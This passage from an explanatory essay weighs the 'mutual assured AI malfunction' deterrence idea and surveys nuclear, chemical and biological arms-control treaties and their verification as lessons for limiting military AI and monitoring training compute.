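AI companies already use AI in their research while people direct the work, so they would approach the proposed line gradually. Satellite photos of a data centre can't show whether a person or a program chose the next experiment. The computers may look much the same from outside whether they are improving the company's own AI or writing software for customers. Abecassis expects AI to speed up research smoothly, with no obvious moment when an outsider could say that recursion had begun.

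Automation could also leave fewer people who know about the work, and so fewer for a foreign intelligence service to recruit. But thousands of automated researchers would need a lot of computing power, and a spy might notice that the human scientists had little left to do. American companies also talk openly about automating AI research. A foreign government that stole one of their models could test whether it could do such research, although the test wouldn't show what the company was using it for.

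On balance, progress up to 2026 has probably made the trigger harder to observe. Governments can tell more easily that a rival is approaching the ability to automate AI research, but they can't easily tell whether it has gained that ability, which is what MAIM requires them to know. Progress can also be sudden. A rival government that relied on satellite pictures would not have foreseen the jumps in hacking ability in April 2026.

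### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Even a state that detects the project in time may not be able to stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice tampering and restart from an earlier copy. Bombs and hackers would also have to reach computers at many sites. MIRI compares this with Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. It probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in games that simulate an AI race between the United States and China. The players often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects slow down, but he had not seen sabotage stop one. He notes that this is a small sample of games.

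Slowing both sides down may not help the one that is behind. If the leader needs another 12 months to finish and its rival needs 18, sabotage that halves the speed of both will raise those times to 24 and 36 months, and the gap will grow from 6 months to 12. The rival gains time to negotiate, but if the talks fail, it will take longer to catch up after the leader finishes.

Soon after the paper came out, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or carries on and suffers sabotage, so the threat gives it little extra reason not to try.

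Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values winning at 100 and loses 10 by trying. If the only danger is sabotage of the project, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10%, so sabotage must succeed at least 90% of the time to deter it. If trying also brings a 20% chance of a wider war in which the state would lose 200, the expected loss rises by 40 and the state needs a chance of success above 50%. The threat is much stronger, but only because it now includes a risk of war. Abecassis also concludes, without using numbers, that threatening only the project may be too weak and that threatening more than the project is far more dangerous.

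Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage will divert money from research to protecting its computers. It may also choose slower methods that frighten its rivals less. If it ignores several small attacks and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will at least know what it intends. These benefits are real, but much more modest than the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" implies.

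### The risk of war

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's AI has to expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believed this, they might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who knew this would not believe Chinese threats of sabotage.

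This is the same kind of threat that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague deterrence works. If it has helped to keep rivals from attacking the American power grid, it could also keep them from attacking American data centres, and so from sabotaging American AI projects. The unsigned reply to Wildeford and Delaney acknowledges that a state could protect its AI by threatening all-out retaliation, and calls this plausible but destabilising.

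A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project could also look like the aggressor, because most governments see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits the state trying to dominate everyone else, and that attitudes will change as governments understand the danger. Attitudes may well change, but a government that attacked before then would have trouble convincing its allies that it was acting in self-defence.

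In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja cited the American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons as an example of preventive action. Five months later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. One case can't show how often limited attacks lead to larger wars. But a state that bombed a Chinese or American data centre would, unlike the states that attacked Iran, be attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

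### Fragile or resilient projects

Abecassis would keep the threat but move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. These activities are easier to see than a change in how a company does research. But the earlier line would also hold back AI that has nothing to do with war, and states would have to accept it long before they felt in immediate danger.

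Two of the original RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that rivals restrain themselves, reassure one another and become more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and also recommends resilience: the United States should make its AI industry better able to withstand disruption. A state that could ride out an attack would have less need to strike first, and its rival would gain less by attacking.

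Frelinger and Mueller want to deter the saboteur, while MAIM is meant to deter the state that races ahead. Their approach needs data centres that can survive an attack, whereas MAIM needs data centres that are easy to disable. Resilience makes more sense if the leader in AI can't dominate its rivals, as Fearon believes. If it can, building a well-protected data centre may frighten a rival into attacking before construction is finished.

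## What nuclear and chemical weapons treaties show

A state that relies on threats has to guess what its rival is building. If the two agree on a treaty, they can set a limit and check that both keep to it. Governments have tried this with nuclear weapons since the early 1970s and with chemical weapons since the 1990s, with mixed results. Their main aim was to restrain one another, but many of the laws that police now use against individuals also come from these treaties.

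### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, has different rules for two groups of states. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help other states get them. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

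A state that gives up the bomb under this bargain may be better off if its neighbours give it up too. Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. If both had built bombs, each would have spent a lot of money and neither would have been safer. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, and both later joined the NPT. Their situation was closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma, so inspections were enough to resolve it.

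In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Only nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, because bombs are expensive and countries such as Germany and Japan had American protection. The treaty also has conspicuous failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

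The NPT's inspections are as unequal as its other terms. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for the five recognised nuclear powers, inspectors could conclude only that material in "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful use or had been properly withdrawn from safeguards. These states volunteer the facilities, and nobody inspects their warheads under the NPT.

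Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Negotiators had already deleted from the draft a direct call for new American and Russian limits and any mention of removing nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

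The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force, but it offers little assurance of security to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow its ruler. Iran was a member of the NPT when the United States and Israel attacked it in 2026, although other governments accused it of breaking the treaty's rules. Rulers who see these cases may doubt that forgoing nuclear weapons will keep them safe.

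### How inspectors account for plutonium

The inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, can't know a government's intentions, so they try to find out whether any nuclear material has gone missing. The IAEA defines the amount that matters as a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for waste. For plutonium it is 8 kg, compared with about 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb.

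Checking a plant is much like checking a shop's stock. In an example with invented numbers, a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 480 kg. It should have 60 kg left. If the inspectors measure 57 kg, the missing amount is

(40 + 500) − (480 + 57) = 3 kg

The missing 3 kg might be stuck in the pipes, or someone might have stolen it. It might also not be missing, because every measurement has some error.

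Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They should then raise the alarm when the missing amount is above 1.645σ. If they also want a 95% chance of noticing a real theft, the theft has to be at least another 1.645σ larger, or 3.29σ in all. To catch the loss of 8 kg, σ can be no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg, which is roughly 0.5% of what this plant received. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, an error of just 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at large plants can't rely on accounts alone, so they also use cameras and seal containers.

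Inspections also have to detect violations quickly. The IAEA estimates that a government with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. It would need 1 to 3 months if the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months if it started from the low-enriched uranium that most nuclear power stations use. Inspectors need to visit more often when this time is shorter, since monthly visits to a store of plutonium metal could come too late. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the agency may accept slower detection in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

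A government can cheat in many ways. It can take 0.7 kg of plutonium a month, which comes to more than 8 kg in a year. It can replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow plutonium from another plant until the inspectors leave. A thief who works at the plant might manage to take small amounts each month, but he can't order every other plant in the country to help. The same accounts can expose both the thief and the government, though the government is much harder to catch.

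A government can also build a plant secretly. Iraq did this before 1991, while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take samples there. States can choose whether to sign it.

All of this depends on the fact that a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are heavy, rare and radioactive, and therefore much easier to track than a computer program. Producing them takes a reactor or an enrichment plant, which no individual is likely to have. An individual would have to steal the material or buy it from a thief, so the main protection against nuclear terrorism is for governments to guard their own stocks. A 1980 convention requires them to protect nuclear material in international transport and to make stealing it a crime.

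### Counting launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons each, so they needed a different kind of treaty. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, they froze the number of their missile launchers. They counted launchers because satellites could photograph a silo or a submarine in port, but not the warheads inside a missile or the spare missiles in a warehouse. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

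The limit applied to launchers, which both countries could see, but not to warheads, which were closer to what they feared. An American missile with three warheads therefore counted the same as a missile with one. Each country added thousands of warheads to its missiles during the 1970s without breaking the agreement.

Later treaties closed much of this gap by letting each side send inspectors to the other's bases. New START, the last of them, took effect in 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. Without the limit on total launchers, a country could have kept hundreds of empty launchers ready and quickly loaded them in a crisis.

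An inspector at a missile base could choose one missile and count the warheads on it. This was only one missile out of several hundred, but a government that was cheating couldn't know which one the inspector would choose. If one missile in ten carried too many warheads, ten random checks would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of them. The two sides also exchanged data, so each inspection tested whether the other government had told the truth.

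Political disputes weakened New START well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, and Russia and the United States stopped sharing data. American intelligence still thought Russia was broadly keeping to the limits, though it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024. This suggests that a limit can survive for a while without inspections, if both sides find it useful and have other ways to watch each other.

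New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving American and Russian nuclear forces without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but without verification, and the United States never formally replied. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both countries wanted to start talks soon (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Donald Trump wanted any new treaty to include China. China has just over 600 warheads, far fewer than Russia or the United States, and refuses to join.

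The talks did not follow. In August, an unnamed source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war. They promised to discuss nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date and announced no arms control talks.

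The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded as many warheads as it could, which it considers highly unlikely. The fastest step would be to put weapons on bombers. The United States has up to 800 weapons available for this and could load hundreds within days or weeks. The federation is more worried about gradual increases, because each side now knows less about the other and so prepares for the worst. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, adds that the two countries have lost the joint commission in which their officials could raise complaints. Without it, either country could respond to a suspicion by adding missiles, even when an explanation might have resolved it.

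### Gas and the taboo against it

Chemical weapons treaties banned use before they banned possession. After gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. States could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. The protocol had no inspectors. In practice it was a promise not to use gas first, and each state could enforce it only by threatening to retaliate.

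Italy violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol by using chemical weapons in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq did the same in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Japan used gas in China in the 1930s and 1940s, though it wasn't bound by the protocol, which it had signed in 1925 and didn't ratify until 1970. But in the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all had large stocks of chemical weapons and never used them against each other's troops.

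Political scientist Richard Price gives the best-known explanation for the restraint in his book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He traces the taboo to a conference in The Hague in 1899, where governments renounced shells filled with poison gas before any army had them. They gave up little by doing so, and the ban didn't prevent the gas attacks of the First World War. But it set gas apart from other weapons, so governments had to justify using it in a way they never had to for artillery. Price doesn't think the horror of gas is enough to explain the restraint, since armies accepted other weapons that kill just as horribly. He also finds that the taboo was weaker when a government thought its enemy uncivilised, as Italy did in Ethiopia.

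Fear of retaliation was certainly part of the reason for restraint, but it explains less about the Pacific in 1945. American planners considered using gas on Iwo Jima, and the United States held back even though Japan could hardly have retaliated against American cities by then. Many officers also disliked gas because it drifted with the wind and forced their own men to fight in masks. The taboo was probably easier to keep because they didn't think they were giving up much.

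### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, goes much further than the protocol. Members may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons. They must declare any they have and destroy them while inspectors watch. They must also declare the factories that make certain industrial chemicals, since some of these chemicals are only a few steps from a weapon.

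Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans purposes as well as substances. It allows chlorine for cleaning swimming pools but not for filling bombs. Police may use tear gas to control riots, but armies may not use it in battle.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, carries out the inspections. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023. The stockpiles came to more than 70,000 tonnes, and few treaties have got rid of so many weapons. Most of this belonged to Russia and the United States, which could no doubt have kept it.

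On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of 1,144 to 1,466 deaths. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its weapons. Other countries destroyed the weapons Syria declared, but the declaration was false, and Bashar al-Assad's government continued to use gas. Rights groups have documented well over 200 chemical attacks during the war.

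The inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was false, and they identified the Syrian armed forces as the attackers in several chemical attacks. In 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, but they couldn't make it tell the truth. When rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the OPCW (2024) still had 19 unresolved questions about the declaration after 11 years of asking.

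Syria's new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found chemical weapons that Assad had hidden, and in August they confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the new head of the OPCW praised this cooperation in November. The search continues, and *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, from the Syrian state news agency SANA, reports that inspectors also found more equipment in November that had probably been used to make or use such weapons.

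The threat of bombing and the convention together removed a large part of Syria's arsenal, which is more than either had achieved alone. They failed to remove the rest because a determined government could hide it, and Russia protected that government in the Security Council. Assad always denied using gas, which suggests that he thought admitting it would harm him and that the taboo still had some force, although it did not protect the people he gassed.

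Inspectors may also be able to show what happened but not who did it. Ukraine gave the OPCW samples from near the front line three times in 2024 and 2025, and independent laboratories found tear gas in all of them. Ukraine had asked only for the chemical to be identified, so the OPCW did not say who had used it. Russia and Ukraine have each accused the other of using such chemicals. The OPCW can't open an investigation on its own initiative. It also doesn't regularly inspect stocks of tear gas, because police forces are allowed to have them.

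### Aum Shinrikyo

In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, showed that a non-state actor could also make nerve gas. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world. The cult had thousands of members, plenty of money and trained scientists.

Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons first. It sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin from vehicles, with no known victims. In 1993 it released anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was one used in animal vaccines, and neighbours complained only of the smell. Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that the group had found chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones.

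Even so, the factory the cult built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly, and its chemists had to make smaller amounts. In June 1994 members killed eight people in Matsumoto by releasing some of it from a lorry near the homes of judges hearing a case against the cult.

On January 1, 1995, a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near one of the cult's buildings. Asahara's followers destroyed much of their stock. In March they expected a police raid, so they quickly made a new, impure batch. On March 20 five of them carried it onto Tokyo subway trains in plastic bags and pierced the bags with sharpened umbrellas. Thirteen people died, a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020, and thousands needed treatment. Purer sarin, spread more effectively, would have killed many more.

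The threat of punishment did not prevent this. Japan has the death penalty, and the cult's leaders had already committed several murders, for which they could expect to hang if the police caught them. In the formula for deterrence, p0 was therefore almost as high as p1, and another attack would add very little to the punishment they expected. They even hoped that the attack would delay the raid. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

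Denial might have worked better. The cult bought its chemicals through front companies, and making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan at the time. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but not yet ratified it. In April 1995, a few weeks after the attack, its parliament passed one law against sarin and another to carry out the convention.

### How treaties between states reach individuals

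Treaties normally bind governments rather than individuals, so a Japanese cult can't violate a treaty that Japan has signed. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires each member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids states to do. Parliament passes the law, officials license and check the companies that handle dangerous chemicals, and the police arrest anyone who tries to make a weapon.

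The US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention can apply to both terrorists and chemical companies, and federal prosecutors have also used it in a personal dispute. In Pennsylvania, Carol Anne Bond put toxic chemicals on the car, letterbox and front door of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. Bond was convicted under the law, but in 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it didn't believe Congress had meant the law to cover such a minor local crime.

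A gap in one country's laws can endanger the others, but in November 2025 the OPCW counted 131 members with complete laws and 62 with only partial ones or none. Almost a third of members had therefore not met a central duty of the convention. Some of these are small countries with few lawyers and little chemical industry, and the OPCW helps them write the laws. The OPCW also planned 200 inspections of industrial sites that year, but several thousand sites are open to inspection, so most go years without a visit.

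The NPT has no equivalent of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its negotiators worried about governments, and for decades few people thought that anyone else could trade in nuclear technology. In 2004, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted running a network that sold designs and equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of the businessmen involved had broken no serious law in the countries where they worked.

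In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540. It requires every state to ban non-state actors from making, acquiring, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard dangerous materials, keep account of them and control their export. The resolution binds all members of the United Nations, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT.

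Some governments objected that 15 states were making law for the whole world. They had a point, because the five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, which the resolution doesn't limit. This omission may also be why it passed unanimously, since governments agree much more easily on measures against terrorists than on limits to their own weapons. The resolution's weakness is that it has no inspectors or penalties. A committee reads states' reports and offers help, but a state that does nothing usually faces no consequences.

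For both chemical and nuclear weapons, police depend on agreements between governments for much of their power to act early. But police can't enforce these laws against a government that is itself the offender, as Assad's was, and they have trouble bringing even its agents to trial. After someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, British police charged three men whom they identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, and none of the three has stood trial.

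### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, making and storing biological weapons. It also requires members to forbid such work on their territory. But it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the official records of the Biological Weapons Convention. In the same years, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme had tens of thousands of staff, many of them at Biopreparat, which claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

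In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed infected meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson and colleagues went to the city and traced where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most had been in a narrow strip of land, and that on one day the wind had blown along this strip from a military laboratory. Animals had died of anthrax further along the same line. Infected meat would not have caused this pattern. By the time the paper was published, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

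The United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had been sure the Americans were still secretly making these weapons. He changed his mind only when he visited American sites in 1991. Without inspections, a state that kept its promise couldn't prove that it had, which gave its rival an excuse to cheat.

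Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet Union. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence in hours and start again from a tiny sample. The American government gave similar reasons for rejecting an inspection plan in 2001, and it also feared for its companies' trade secrets. But when British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991, after a defector had told them what to look for, they soon found signs of weapons work. A programme of that size was hard to explain away, but inspectors would have much less chance of finding a small one.

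A state programme can also supply an individual. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines in an army laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, he needed no foreign supplier and had a legal reason to work with the bacteria.

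### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it limits | How others check | How it covers individuals | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NPT (1970)** | Which states may have nuclear weapons | The IAEA accounts for material and inspects sites | Indirectly, because states guard their material; other agreements make theft a crime | Nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than Kennedy feared; North Korea left and built a bomb |
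| **US–Russian treaties (1972–2026)** | Launchers, and later warheads too | Satellites; later also data exchanges and inspections | Not at all | Large cuts after the Cold War; no limits since February 2026 |
| **Geneva Protocol (1925)** | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | No system of its own | Not at all | Little use between the great powers after 1925; Italy and Iraq broke it |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention (1997)** | Making, having and using chemical weapons | Declarations, inspections and supervised destruction | Members must pass criminal laws; 131 have complete ones | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria hid weapons and used them |
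| **Biological Weapons Convention (1975)** | Making and having biological weapons | No inspectors; complaints go to the Security Council | Members must forbid such work on their territory | The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
| **Resolution 1540 (2004)** | Access by non-state actors to all three kinds of weapon | A committee reads states' reports | Directly, through the laws that every state must pass | Many new laws, but uneven ones, and no penalty for states that do nothing |

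## Whether limits on military AI can be agreed and verified

Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on plutonium or missiles, which inspectors can weigh or count, because software such as a targeting program can't be weighed and is easy to copy. Governments that want to limit military AI have to find something about it that they can define and check. They also have to want the limit enough to give up the technology's benefits.

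### Why some arms control succeeds

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that past agreements succeeded or failed depending on whether states wanted the limit and could make it work.

How much states want to limit a weapon depends on its military value and on how horrible it seems. It may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, can't spare civilians or makes war more likely. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than gas, yet states have largely given up gas and kept nuclear weapons, because nothing else does what nuclear weapons do. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer CNAS report by the same two authors, adds that gas has some military value, since even the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks that restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. States can therefore give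 up a weapon of some value if it isn't decisive.

Whether a limit works depends first on how clear the line is. The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so in 1915 the German army released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. States must also be able to comply. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

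Each side must also be able to see whether the other is complying, and an agreement is easier if it needs few states. Whether it is legally binding seems to matter much less. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

When a technology is new, negotiators also have to guess how it will develop. The ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power or construction.

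### Three possible limits

The table applies these conditions to three limits on military AI. The ratings are rough judgements, and Lamberth and Scharre didn't score these limits.

| | Ban on all military AI | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Human control of nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value given up** | Very high | High | Low for most nuclear powers |
| **Horror or danger** | Low for most uses | High | Very high |
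| **Clarity of the line** | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| **Ease of complying** | Very hard | Hard in combat | Fairly easy |
| **Ease of checking** | Almost impossible | Poor | Almost impossible |
| **States needed** | Nearly all | Dozens | Nine |

A ban on all military AI would cover uses that nobody finds horrifying, such as predicting when an army's lorries will break down. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century governments promising to fight without any industrial technology. Those governments did sometimes manage to limit particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets.

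Armies would give up less under a ban on only those autonomous weapons that target people, because they could still use autonomous weapons against tanks and radar stations. But such a ban could be hard to verify, since a drone that targets tanks may look exactly like one that targets soldiers. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

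Giving up drones to make a rule about software easier to enforce has become much less realistic. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Neither country is likely to give them up.

Human control of nuclear launch has the best prospects of the three. Only nine states would have to agree, their leaders mostly want to keep the decision for themselves, and a few officials control the systems involved. But Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival couldn't observe the role of AI in nuclear command. The limit might hold anyway, because automated launch can't deter rivals who don't know about it, so a state gains little by adopting it secretly.

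However, states can have reasons to automate in secret. The Soviet Union secretly built a partly automatic launch system, Perimeter, in part to reassure its own leaders that they could wait before retaliating. Launch on warning also blurs the line between human and automated control, because a president is formally in control even if the warning comes from an AI system.

### Why inspections can make a state less safe

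When states can't see whether their rivals comply, they can agree to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections often fail because inspectors learn too much. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows the problem. State B has promised state A not to build a new weapon, and the agreement is worth 50 to each state. If B cheats and A doesn't notice, B gets 90. If A catches it, the agreement ends in conflict and B gets 10. With a chance d of detection, cheating is worth 90 − 80d to B on average, so B keeps its promise only if d is at least 50%.

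A's satellites and spies give it only a 20% chance of catching B, so B has to admit inspectors. Without the inspectors' information, attacking B would be worth 30 to A. If every 10 points that inspections add to the chance of detection also add 4 to the value of an attack, then at a 70% chance an attack is worth 50, the same as the agreement. Inspections that give A between a 50% and a 70% chance of catching B are therefore good enough for A and safe enough for B.

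If the inspectors see more of B's defences, each 10-point rise in the chance of detection might add 10 to the value of an attack for A. A would then be tempted to attack once the chance of detection passed 40%, but B can't be trusted to comply when it is below 50%. So no level of inspection works, even though both states would gain from the agreement.

Dividing the gains differently doesn't help in this case, because B needs at least 90 − 80d to stay honest and A needs at least 10 + 100d to refrain from attacking. Together they need 100 + 20d, but the agreement is worth only 100. Better satellites could help, because they don't require B to open its bases. If A could reach a 50% chance of detection by itself, B would need 50 and A only 30, and they could agree without inspectors.

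Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, whose construction spies could watch, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

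Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries. Better inspections would not have prevented all of this spending, since the rivals also had other reasons to arm. But the cases show that a state may refuse inspections even when it has nothing to hide.

In their model, if inspections revealed whether a state was complying but nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Engineers who design checks on AI therefore have to make them accurate and also limit what else they reveal.

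### Technology with civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. It sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

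| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: hardly any agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found there, and it has no inspectors. In the late 1970s, the superpowers tried to ban weapons that attack satellites. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The United States refused and couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

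A technology can also move out of the dead zone. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on missiles, partly because space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in code that an inspector can't see from outside, and revealing that code could expose many of a government's other weapons and products. Their prediction is plausible, but it goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that only improve other weapons and include just five cases in the dead zone. They suggest that states should limit how rivals use AI, which others can observe, instead of what rivals possess. But a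 violation would then become visible only after it had done its damage.

### What inspectors could check

Most work on verification concerns the training of very large models, because that training needs a lot of equipment. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If a chip such as Nvidia's H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to do that many. A government would have trouble hiding so many chips or doing the same work quickly with a few hundred.

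*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or restrict AI and concluded that the ones treaties need most are the least mature.

#### Chips

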